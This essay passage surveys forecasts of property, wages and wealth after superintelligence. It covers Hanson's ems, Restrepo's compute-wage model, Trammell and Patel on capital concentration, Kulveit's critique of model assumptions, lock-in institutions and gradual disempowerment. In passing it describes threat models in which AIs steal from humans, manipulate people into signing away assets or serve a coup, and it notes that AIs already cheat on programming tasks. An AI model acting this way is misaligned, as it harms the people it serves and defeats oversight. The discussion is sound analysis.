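Whether property would hold depends most on the number of independent powers. Assadi concedes that it would not restrain a single AI that could do everything for itself, since nobody else's reaction would matter to it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* says it is hard to tell whether there will be one such AI or several. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips, at 5–10%. The case for human property weakens as that probability rises, and the estimate is a personal judgement made before most of that year's progress.

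If there are several powers, the order of events matters. AIs that had earned wages and built up savings for decades before they could do without humans would have a lot to lose from a general loss of confidence in property, unlike AIs that went from owning nothing to being unbeatable within a year.

How AIs decide whom to trust would also matter. If they rely on past behaviour, an AI that steals from humans would look less trustworthy to the others, and the 4.75% in the earlier example might be easy to reach. If they can inspect one another reliably, they would learn almost nothing more from the theft. Researchers can study a simple version of this question before superintelligence exists by checking whether AI agents that watch another agent cheat a weaker party become less willing to deal with the cheater.

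Distance weakens the protection that others' reactions provide. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. An agent that discounts the future by one part in a million each year would count a loss of 200 a million years from now as about 74 today, less than the 95 it could gain now. An agent that didn't discount at all would still have a million years to prepare its defences. Property might therefore hold within a solar system but fail between galaxies, unless something already there could prevent the attack.

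Secure property rights would still not guarantee that today's owners stayed rich. *on owning galaxies* warns that an advanced AI could surely get people to sign everything away in a legally binding contract. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property by earning more than humans and investing their earnings, much as industrialists overtook landowners. Someone who owns shares today would need secure title to keep them, plus either the judgement to refuse a very persuasive buyer or a law that made such sales void.

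## Deriving wages and wealth from economic models, and what the models assume

If property rights hold and people keep what they legally own, a forecaster can ask what their work would earn and who would end up with most of the wealth. Economists answer such questions with models. They assume a technology, specify what it can produce and at what cost, and calculate the equilibrium wages and prices. The answers can be exact, but they depend on the assumptions, and modellers often leave unstated the ones that every past economy has satisfied.

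### Workers that employers can copy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) tried to show that people can predict a good deal about life after a disruptive technology. The book assumes a single invention, the brain emulation or "em", and applies standard results from physics, computer science and economics to it. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, with that person's habits and skills. An employer could train one em for a job and then make a million copies.

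Ordinary supply and demand then determine what ems earn. Suppose the hardware for one em costs $9,000 and lasts three years, and power costs $1,000 a year, so running the em costs $4,000 a year. If a job pays $30,000 a year, anyone who adds another copy gains $26,000 a year, so people keep adding them. Each copy pushes pay down a little, and copying stops being profitable when pay reaches about $4,000.

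Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage would also cover a share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Training that cost $1 million would add $100 per copy if 10,000 copies shared it. In the book, he expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, or about $16,000 in the example, once emulations of 1,000 different people compete for jobs.

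Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, called this model a colossal failure for biological humans but thought it would work for minds that people can copy like software. He was much less convinced by the rest of Robin Hanson's book The Age of Em, which describes a society of such minds, or "ems". Hanson often reasons that ems would behave as people do, but also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. In a list of objections on Econlib (2016), Caplan asked why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, much of Hanson's picture of em society would be roughly the opposite of the truth. The wage forecast would still hold, because it depends on the cost of a copy rather than its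 personality.

The wage prediction depends on employers being free to copy minds. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, though only with a lot of surveillance. A country that set a minimum wage alone would be at a disadvantage, and its employers would be tempted to hide copies.

The book also assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. This now looks very unlikely, since nobody has emulated a human brain and other AI systems already do a lot of skilled work. The book's detailed forecasts of em cities and families therefore describe a world that probably won't exist. But the argument about pay applies to any worker that employers can copy at a known cost.

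Rising wages today would not refute the prediction that machines will eventually lower them. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes machines that at first take only the few jobs where they have the biggest advantage. They make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise. Once machines do most jobs, the replacement of workers can outweigh this effect, and wages then fall along with the price of computers.

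### When computing sets the wage

Restrepo reaches a similar rule for machines that are not copies of people. In the long run, a worker whose job machines can also do earns

W = A × C

where C is the amount of computing needed to replace the worker in the most demanding work they can do, and A is the extra output that one more unit of computing produces. Suppose a firm could replace an accountant with a computer that rents for $20 an hour. It won't pay the accountant more than $20. If other uses for computers drive the rent up to $50, the accountant can earn up to $50. Human work keeps some value as long as it frees a computer to do something else.

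Total income can meanwhile grow far beyond wages. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. If the amount of bottleneck work is fixed, the economy can't keep growing unless the price of that work rises without limit, but it can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and some supplementary work may stay with people because it pays too little to justify the computing power. After that, people's work adds to what machines produce, but production no longer requires both.

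Labour's share of income is at most H/(Q + H), where H is the computing needed to replace everyone's work and Q is all the computing that exists. Eight billion brains at 10^16 operations per second each come to about 10^26. If that were the right value for H, labour could receive at most half of all income once computers reached a total of 10^26 operations per second, and at most 0.1% once they reached 10^29. The speed of a brain is only a rough guide to the computing needed to replace a person's work, but a different value for H would only change when the limit reaches a given level, and the limit would still fall as computing grows.

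Hanson instead expects the share of income going to wages to rise. The difference is mostly one of accounting. Hanson counts an em as a worker, whereas in Restrepo's model the computer that does the work is capital and its earnings go to its owner.

The two also seem to disagree about whether pay will fall. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means the knowledge of how to do all useful work with computers. If a small group of workers withdrew to a zone without AGI, they could produce what they used to. No such rearrangement can raise total output in a competitive economy, so these workers must add at least as much to the economy with AGI as they would produce in the zone. Competitive wages equal what workers add, so total wages can't be lower than they were. Some workers' wages may still fall while others'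 rise.

The proof assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. If the people in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the machines for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but argues that AGI would help expand the supply of such inputs, and that the combined total of wages and returns to land would still rise. Wages alone could still fall, however, leaving people who own no land worse off.

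Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explores this possibility with a standard formula in which output is proportional to L^a × K^b, where L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital, and a and b add up to 1 or less. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, with a fixed supply of land accounting for the other 0.1. Wages are then proportional to L^(−0.4) × K^0.3. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages halve. If both grow a trillionfold, wages fall by about 94%. Better technology could offset this by doubling the output from the same inputs each time labour and capital grew a thousandfold. If a and b added up to 1, equal growth in labour and capital would not lower wages, so the forecast depends heavily on how much a resource in fixed supply limits production.

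Wages during the transition also matter. In Restrepo's model, they change smoothly if a shortage of computers is what delays automation. If computers are plentiful and software causes the delay, wages can drop abruptly when a program becomes able to do the last task that only a certain group of workers could do.

### Who would own the machines

When nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, differences in ownership matter more than differences in pay. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this point to revive a theory of Thomas Piketty's. Piketty had argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth concentrates indefinitely unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think the theory was wrong about the past but would be right under full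 automation.

In the past, owners who accumulated machines needed people to operate them. Suppose owners have $100 billion of machines that earn 10% a year, or $10 billion, and then double their holdings to $200 billion. If workers are scarce, the return might fall to 4%, which would reduce the owners' income to $8 billion while wages rise. If machines can operate themselves, the return might fall only to 9%, which would raise the owners' income to $18 billion. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not replaced labour easily, at least in the United States.

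They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Under full automation, they expect the figure for income to settle at around 0.95 if everyone faces the same tax rate, saves the same fraction, earns the same return and suffers no shocks. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

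If some people save more or earn higher returns than others, inequality keeps growing. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, one growing by 10% a year and the other by 8%. The first family is about six times as rich after a century and about 9,600 times as rich after five centuries. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and particularly to those who saved the most and invested for the long run. Owning an asset would not be enough to keep up if, like an ordinary house, it does not help make computers, robots or energy. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing.

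The forecast assumes that governments don't tax capital heavily and progressively. A country that imposed such taxes alone would struggle, because investors could put their new money elsewhere. If two countries start with equal capital that earns 5% a year, Trammell and Patel estimate that the one with lower taxes would have twice as much after about a decade. If capital earned 100% a year, the same gap would take a year or less to develop.

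### Things people want from people

Machines may never replace people at everything that buyers value. Some people want to hear a human sing, even if a robot could sound the same. Trammell calls such goods "human-intrinsic" in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and shows that even a mild taste for them could keep labour's share high. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

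where K is the amount of machine-made goods they have and L is the amount of human-intrinsic goods. N is the most satisfaction that the existing kinds of machine-made goods could ever provide. Human-intrinsic goods can never provide more than 1. In a competitive market, the price of each good reflects how much satisfaction one more unit would bring.

The table keeps L at 1 and compares two cases. In one, N stays at 10. In the other, inventors create new kinds of machine-made goods fast enough for N to grow in step with K.

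| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human work if N stays at 10 | Share if N grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

If no new kinds of goods appear, people have so much of the existing ones that another unit is almost worthless to them, and they spend nearly all their money on human company and performance. The same taste for human work has almost no effect if new kinds of goods do appear.

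Trammell expects new inventions to keep drawing spending away from scarce human services. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people went on to invent cars, smartphones and other things to buy. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because rivals kept introducing new drinks. These comparisons show that people have usually found substitutes for scarce products, though none of those products was human attention.

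Forethought gives other reasons for doubt. Land and historical artefacts would stay scarce too. People may never have enough lawyers or weapons, since each side wants more than its rival. Time is also scarce, and someone with much better entertainment at home might not go to a human concert even if it were free. People who never tire of accumulating capital would also save more than those who spend on performers, so the savers' tastes would gradually dominate the economy.

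Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, is less willing to predict. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more highly if a person had made it. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made one did not change. This suggests that buyers valued a connection with the artist, which mass production weakens. The experiment did not measure how much they would pay for a human doctor to deliver a machine's diagnosis, and Imas said economists lack the data to answer such questions.

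### What the models take for granted

In February 2026 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that most economic modelling of life after AGI is irrelevant or misleading. A model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks the mathematics is usually right, and that the hard part is deciding what to leave out. There are so many possible models that an economist with different intuitions could often have supported a different conclusion with equally good mathematics. Kulveit worries most about assumptions so basic that nobody thinks to state them.

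One assumption is that all consumers are human. Companies pursue profit, but the profit eventually goes to people who spend it on things they want. If AIs owned capital and had aims of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption too. A model that left it out would misjudge what the economy produces and for whom.

Economists also tend to treat people's preferences as fairly stable and self-interested. Kulveit compares people among superintelligences to a five-year-old among adults. The child has real preferences, but parents can usually change them, often just by explaining consequences or offering something new. The child also knows much less, which is why the law limits what adults may do with children. If AIs could shape human wants as easily, a forecast based on what people want today would be unreliable. Kulveit suggests economists might learn from existing models of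 how families pass on their tastes and beliefs.

Counting the participants could also be difficult, since copies of one AI may act as a single seller and AIs might merge or split. A reader of Kulveit's essay added that most models assume nearly perfect competition, while AI seems likely to concentrate market power, especially among hardware makers.

The line between capital and labour may not last either. A tractor makes a farmer more productive but can't learn a new job, and nobody can quickly manufacture more farmers. An AI could be manufactured like a tractor and learn like a farmer, and it might belong to a company or to itself. Slavery already blurred the line, since slaves worked like other people but their owners bought and sold them as property. Hanson's and Restrepo's opposite forecasts for labour's share show how much can depend on where a model draws the line.

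Kulveit makes similar points about enforced property and the boundary of the firm.

The economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). In the 1960s, data from several countries suggested that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But suppose firms hire more people during inflation because they mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products. If a government tries to use this pattern by making high inflation permanent, firms will learn to expect the inflation and stop making the mistake, and the pattern will disappear.

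Economists responded by building models from things they thought a policy change would not affect, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. Kulveit's critique applies to these models too, because superintelligences might also change the preferences. It affects some forecasts more than others. The forecast that copying lowers pay assumes only that somebody profits from adding copies, whereas the forecast that people will always pay for human singers depends entirely on people's tastes.

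One reader asked Kulveit which conclusions fail, since forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking share for human labour seemed to hold even if AIs consume things and influence what people want. Kulveit named Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and Trammell and Patel's essay. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at roughly 1 in 1,000 for Acemoglu's paper and 1 in 100 for the essay. For details, he mostly pointed to analyses that an AI model had written.

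The reader was largely right about human labour's share. If AIs own capital and spend the income, humans still receive a shrinking part of the total. But the forecast about who ends up rich could be entirely wrong. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) doubts that owning all the capital at the start would let people keep living off AI's output in a competitive economy. Kulveit summarised Beren's reasons in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay: rapid change creates new kinds of capital, investors can't easily buy a share of everything, and AIs would know better than humans what to buy. Inequality could then be as extreme as Trammell and Patel predict, but with AIs as the owners instead of today's rich families.

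### Comparative advantage with copyable workers

Economists often argue that people would keep their jobs even if AIs were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer earns $300 an hour and types twice as fast as an assistant. An hour of typing costs the lawyer $300 in lost fees, and the assistant could do the same typing in two hours, so hiring the assistant makes sense at any wage below $150 an hour.

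Kulveit points out that this depends on the lawyer being unable to do both jobs at once. If the lawyer could run a copy for $1 an hour, the copy would do the typing, and the assistant could earn at most 50 cents. Comparative advantage would still hold, but it would no longer protect the assistant's income. Kulveit notes that the theory is consistent with wages at one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which at the US federal minimum of $7.25 would be less than a tenth of a cent an hour.

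At such a wage, the trouble of employing someone would outweigh the value of their work. Kulveit gives the example of five-year-olds, who could do some useful things but whom hardly anyone would employ even if it were legal. Patel expects AIs to organise production around their own speed and ways of communicating, which would make it hard to fit humans in. Trammell adds that a person could lower the quality of the whole product by doing a tenth of the job more slowly or less well than the machines.

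The cost of a copy therefore matters more than the principle of comparative advantage, which can't be used to predict whether people will earn a little or a lot. If computers are cheap and have few better uses, human pay could be tiny. If AIs find so many valuable uses for computers that the rent stays high, then under Restrepo's formula people could earn a lot by doing work that would otherwise occupy a computer.

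### Ten assumptions at 60%

Kulveit calls an assumption crucial if changing it could reverse the result. Suppose an analysis depends on ten of these, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

The calculation is correct, but the answer depends heavily on how many assumptions matter and how they are related. If only three could reverse the result, the chance that all three hold is 0.6^3, or about 22%. Assumptions can also share a cause. Suppose one of the ten is that humans stay in control of AI, and each of the other nine has a 95% chance of holding if humans stay in control and 7.5% if they don't. Each of the nine still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is 0.6 × 0.95^9, or about 38%.

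| How the assumptions are related | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|
| Ten, all independent | 0.6% |
| Three, all independent | 22% |
| Ten, nine of which usually hold if humans stay in control | 38% |
| Ten that always hold or fail together | 60% |

One assumption can also make another less likely. Ben Thompson argued in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, that it would be odd for AI to become so capable and still obey humans and the property laws of 2025. If two assumptions each have a 60% chance of being true but tend to exclude each other, the chance that both are true could be as low as 20%, compared with 36% if they were independent. Kulveit thinks some economists mistakenly combine conflicting assumptions when they treat AIs as capital that anyone can reproduce and also expect comparative advantage to protect human jobs.

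Even if a model's assumptions fail, its conclusion may be right for another reason. Suppose the assumptions have a 5% chance of holding, and wealth has a 90% chance of concentrating if they hold and a 50% chance if they don't. The overall chance is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 52%. Someone who rejects the model should go back to what they believed without it, which need not be the opposite of the model's prediction.

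### Stating and reading a conditional forecast

Kulveit recommends two ways of handling the problem. A forecaster can widen the analysis to include everything that might reverse the result, even if that means studying governments and weapons. Or they can keep the model narrow and state clearly where it applies, since it would be a mistake to present a narrow model as a prediction about the world.

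Trammell and Patel make both conditional and unconditional claims. They write that they aim only to explore what follows if one accepts Piketty's model and believes that AI will bring about a world of capital-driven growth. But their subtitle, which many readers will remember, calls Piketty "probably right about the future" without conditions. In January 2026 they added a definition of full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could make every good or a close substitute. They explained that people might still work and even earn very high wages, so readers who had taken the phrase to mean that nobody would have a job had misunderstood the forecast.

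*dos capital* shows how to read such an essay. It lists eight premises behind the forecast and marks four as implicit: that the world still supports human life, that humans own most of the capital, that they can make sensible decisions about it, and that others respect property on any scale. It agrees that the conclusion follows if all eight hold, but disputes the premises.

The forecasts in this field would be easier to compare if their authors stated them in the same form:

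| Forecast | Main conditions | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls to about the cost of running a copy | Anyone may copy a capable worker, and employers compete | Governments or a cartel restrict copying |
| Human labour's share of income falls towards zero | Computing keeps growing, and machines can supply nearly everything buyers want more of | People run out of new machine-made things to want |
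| Total wages are at least as high as before | Markets are competitive, and only labour and computing are scarce | Machines outbid people for land or energy |
| Today's richest families end up with almost everything | Full automation, secure human ownership, no heavy tax on capital | AIs or governments acquire the capital |

Imas recommends working backwards from an outcome to the conditions it would require. Some people fear that automation will shrink the economy because workers who lose their jobs will stop spending. In the interview with Patel, Imas said this would happen only if the owners of capital wanted to buy nothing more and also did not invest their savings. It is hard to believe they would stop investing while new data centres were highly profitable, so a shrinking economy looks unlikely, though nobody can assign it an exact probability.

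A forecast should also specify how long its conditions have to last. If two equal fortunes grow by 10% and 8% a year, the first becomes about 9,600 times as large as the second after five centuries. If there is a 1% chance each year that war or confiscation interrupts this growth, the chance of avoiding an interruption for that long is less than 1%. If the fortunes grow by 100% and 80% a year, the same gap opens in about 87 years, and the chance of avoiding an interruption is about 42%. Faster growth makes the forecast of extreme inequality more plausible, because property and human control would not have to last as long.

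## Reasoning from who holds power and what they want

Many economic forecasts depend on what powerful people or machines allow, and would fail if a government restricted the copying of workers or taxed capital heavily. A forecaster could therefore skip the economics and ask who will be in charge and what they will want.

### Bostrom's tracks

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity, Bostrom suggested that predicting the world after the Singularity mostly means predicting what the creators of superintelligence will value. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what superintelligences value. With very advanced technology, superintelligences could then make the world fit those values closely.

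There may be few candidate end states. Bostrom proposed listing the values that many of the most influential people will probably hold at the time. Each value defines an end state that contains as much as possible of whatever it favours, such as pleasure. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because once events start towards one of these end states, they continue until they reach it.

The hypothesis assumes that the creators succeed in passing on their values. Bostrom thought they would fail only through a serious mistake. A superintelligence could in principle want to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to see why anyone would build one that did. This now looks too optimistic, since developers still have no reliable way to give an AI exactly the values they intend. Even a correct guess about the values might not be enough to predict the outcome, because it could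 be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would satisfy them best.

The track hypothesis also implies little directly about economic institutions. A ruler who wanted only to maximise pleasure might have no use for property, while one who wanted people to live as they chose, each with their own share of resources, would need something very like it. Under the second kind of ruler, an institution could last because it was useful or because the ruler valued it for its own sake.

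### Why the number of powers matters

If there is a single dominant power, its aims predict a lot, because nobody can stop it from getting what it wants. Economic reasoning is less useful in that case. A company that wastes steel in a competitive market loses money to rivals that don't, but a dominant power with no rivals could waste steel indefinitely. An economist could still work out the most efficient way to achieve the power's goal, but would first have to know the goal.

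When there are several powers, their spending can depend more on their rivalry than on their goals. Suppose two equally strong powers share a solar system, and one wants only to compose music and the other only to prove theorems. Either one alone would spend nearly everything on its goal. Together, each might spend 40% of its resources on weapons that neither wants, because the other is arming too. A forecaster could predict the weapons without knowing either power's goal, but would need to know whether the two could make a disarmament agreement that both trusted.

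When there are several powers, their aims still matter. Two powers that want exactly the same outcome have little reason to fight, and a power that cares only about its own territory is easier to coexist with than one that wants everything.

A single dominant power can also contain rivals. If ten people jointly controlled an unbeatable AI, nobody outside the group could resist them, but they would still have to agree on what to do with the world. They might divide it among themselves and have the AI enforce the boundaries, which would be a form of property even if everyone else owned nothing.

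### How an institution could last for millions of years

A ruler's aims are a good guide to the distant future only if they persist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could make them persist. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an institution could then pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They mainly argue that this would be technically possible, and say much less about how likely it is.

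The institution would first have to record its goal in enough detail. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. But an institution could store whole artificial minds that understood its goal and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose.

The institution could protect these records by keeping several copies and using the majority value wherever they differ. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and with five, about once in 100,000. These figures hold only if the copies are damaged independently, so the institution would spread them across the Earth and eventually into space.

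The institution would also need loyal workers. Rulers today rely on officials and soldiers who have aims of their own, whereas AGIs could do all the necessary work, including policing, without being superintelligent. A dominant institution could use slow and costly methods to make them loyal, because it could ban any faster rivals.

Its AIs might still change their values as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, or have their decisions checked by copies that had learned less. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of their claims about making AIs loyal and keeping them loyal, but they think an institution could probably eliminate almost all unwanted drift in its AIs'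 values.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. It could assign an AI to watch each person on Earth. In 2022, about $10 an hour could already rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain. Foreign armies, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, would not exist under a world government. Longer lives alone would make less difference. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

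Lock-in doesn't require dictatorship. An institution could permanently protect elections and let voters change everything else. It could also preserve or ban private property for as long as the institution lasted. A forecaster therefore can't infer from the argument which economic institutions to expect, only that those in place at a certain moment might last for an extremely long time.

*AGI and Lock-in* also gives a reason to expect lock-in eventually. If the world has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state that it will never leave, the chance that it has done so is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. The yearly chance might not stay fixed, though, because settlers could spread so far through space that nobody could ever control them all. Finnveden and colleagues would count that as lock-in too, since it would permanently rule out a single world order. Such a broad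 definition makes lock-in easier to predict, but we learn less from predicting it about what the world would be like.

### Whether anyone could become dominant

Goldstein and Salib object that the argument starts with an institution whose military and economic dominance nobody can contest, and no such institution has ever existed. They think the most important question is whether and how one could arise, which depends more on politics than on technology. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights help prevent one from arising. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival groups might jointly build AIs to enforce a compromise between them. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people who can already bind themselves with contracts and laws would want such a strong and long-lasting deal.

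This is a good reply to lock-in by agreement, but a coup doesn't need most people's agreement. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, lists several ways AI could help someone establish a totalitarian regime, including AIs that are secretly or openly loyal to one person or group, and much better surveillance. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every past ruler depended on people who could refuse orders, and AGI might end that dependence.

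Values might stop changing even without a dominant institution. Finnveden and colleagues think this could happen by default if no major technologies were left to invent, people no longer died of old age, and anyone could easily give an AI any goal. All goals would also have to be equally easy to pursue, so that none gave its holders an advantage. Many powers could then exist whose aims never changed. Those aims would not determine who owned what, and economic institutions would still depend on how the powers bargained with one another. As Goldstein and Salib point out, markets work even when the people in them are selfish and stay that way.

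### Too little time to replace the present order

In a comment under *on owning galaxies*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to expect today's institutions to survive without anyone deliberately locking them in. He defends this as one of many possible scenarios. AI companies train their models to follow a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Alexander expects future specifications to contain roughly the instructions an employer would give a good remote worker: serve users well, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company, and in some circumstances defer to a board. He thinks companies will have little time to change their approach between building AIs that can do a remote worker's job and building superintelligence.

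Officials would then ask law-abiding superintelligences for advice and follow it. The new economy would grow out of the old one, and money could keep its value. The people in charge would be rich and have a stake in the existing order, and anyone who wanted to overthrow it would have very little time. In this argument, a faster transition protects institutions, although people often assume it would change them more. Speed could have the opposite effect if it let one company get far ahead before anyone else could react.

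In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander expects companies to want AIs that obey the company, and governments to want AIs that obey the government. Neither is likely to tell an AI to follow its own moral judgement. If many companies and governments had powerful AIs, nobody could assemble a coalition strong enough for a coup, just as nobody can today. Normal democratic rules would still apply, and today's governments could survive. Voters might then decide to tax immortal, unemployed billionaires heavily, which Alexander finds "pretty likely".

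Readers of Alexander's comment objected, among other things, that AIs don't reliably follow their specifications even now, since they sometimes cheat on programming tasks. Alexander replied that he wasn't claiming they were fully aligned. He was forecasting that, if humans survive, it may be because companies kept trying to align AIs in this way and eventually succeeded.

Another objection was that companies wrote these documents for chatbots. According to the discussion, OpenAI instructs models in its specification not to enforce the law or morality. An AI that won't steal may still do nothing to stop a thief, so people who own houses or shares would need someone else to protect their property.

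Readers also doubted that a specification could restrain the people who write it. One pointed out that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key positions. Alexander thought this would be hard to repeat at an AI company, because the chief executive would have to replace the alignment team with obedient and extremely competent people, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. Another reader replied that the whole company might act together against the rest of the world, leaving nobody inside to deceive. Alexander's argument is weaker in that scenario, where it depends on rival companies and governments being strong enough to respond.

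One reader pointed out that shareholders seem to lose their importance even in *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, a small committee of officials and executives controls the AIs. Alexander answered that wealth still exists in that ending, and some people become trillionaires. Money could still buy a penthouse in Manhattan, but no longer control over the most important technology in the world. Whether money has survived as an institution depends on which of its uses one means.

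### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their economies and governments even if Alexander is right and every AI follows its specification and obeys the law. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence institutions because institutions can't run without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

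A government funded by taxes on skilled workers has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. A ruler who depends on soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. If AIs produced most of the revenue and did the policing, both reasons to treat people well would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded by oil, whose governments can more easily ignore their citizens.

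Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant, until voting made little difference. Nobody would have to plan this. Companies and states that kept people in charge would lose ground to rivals that let AIs decide, so even those who disliked the change would feel pressure to join in.

This pressure depends on competition, so the thesis applies best to a world with many agents. A single dominant power that wanted people to stay in charge could accept the loss of efficiency, because no rival would overtake it. If it did not want that, people would lose influence because of its aims, as the track hypothesis would predict.

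Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. For example, if total income grows from 100 to 10,000 and people's income grows from 100 to 200, they can buy twice as much, but their share of spending falls from 100% to 2%. In the absolute case, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

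Carvalho describes a more deliberate version, which he considers unlikely but potentially catastrophic. Elites who no longer needed other people's work would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. The largest AI companies could also pressure whole countries by cutting off services their economies relied on, which would have much the same effect as a national strike.

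### Whether people would push back

Goldstein and Salib think voters would prevent most of this. If AI took most people's jobs, a majority would want the government to redistribute income. People would then remain the economy's main customers, so their wants would still determine what it produced. In the earlier example, taxes could raise people's income from 200 to 6,000 and their share of spending from 2% to 60%.

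They also reject the comparison with oil states, because the theory behind it applies to governments that live on income from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. If citizens owned the AIs, the government would depend on those citizens for tax on the AIs' earnings, and the citizens could threaten to stop production.

But this threat is weaker than a strike by workers. A government can arrest a striking engineer, but it can't use the engineer's skills without some cooperation. If it seized a data centre, it might be able to keep running the AIs inside. Goldstein and Salib add that if a single private company owned all the AIs, voters could easily have the government redistribute its wealth. This assumes that the police, and the AIs that help them, would still carry out the voters' decision, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. They also warn that redistribution could make the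 problem worse, because people's reliance on government payments shifts power from them to the government.

The threat of revolt might still restrain rulers. Goldstein and Salib find it hard to say whether revolts would become less likely. Governments would be better at detecting them, but new technology might give ordinary people more powerful weapons. AIs with goals of their own might also come into conflict with rulers.

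In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the broader criticism that the thesis includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. Societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it, so a realistic account should include conflict. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists. Economic institutions after the Singularity might then depend on laws or revolutions that came before it.

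Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. That is a good reason to expect a struggle, but we can't infer from it who would win. Much may depend on timing, because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. People who wait until AIs can do their jobs will have lost one of their main ways of applying pressure.

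### What each view predicts

Continuity and gradual disempowerment could look the same for years, because elections, courts, companies and money would still exist under both. They differ in what those institutions do, and especially in whom they serve. If AIs controlled most spending, prices might still allocate steel and electricity efficiently, but mostly to projects that did nothing for people.

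| View | Form | Function | Existing claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track hypothesis | Whatever suits the dominant power | Helps achieve that power's aims, which may not include human welfare | Last only if that power honours them |
| Lock-in | Whatever the dominant institution preserves | Helps achieve the aims it has preserved | Could last for millions of years, or end at once |
| Continuity | Mostly today's laws, companies and governments | Still meets people's needs | Mostly last, unless voters tax them away |
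| Gradual disempowerment | Mostly today's, at least at first | Still coordinates production, but less and less for people | May last on paper while people's share of the economy shrinks |

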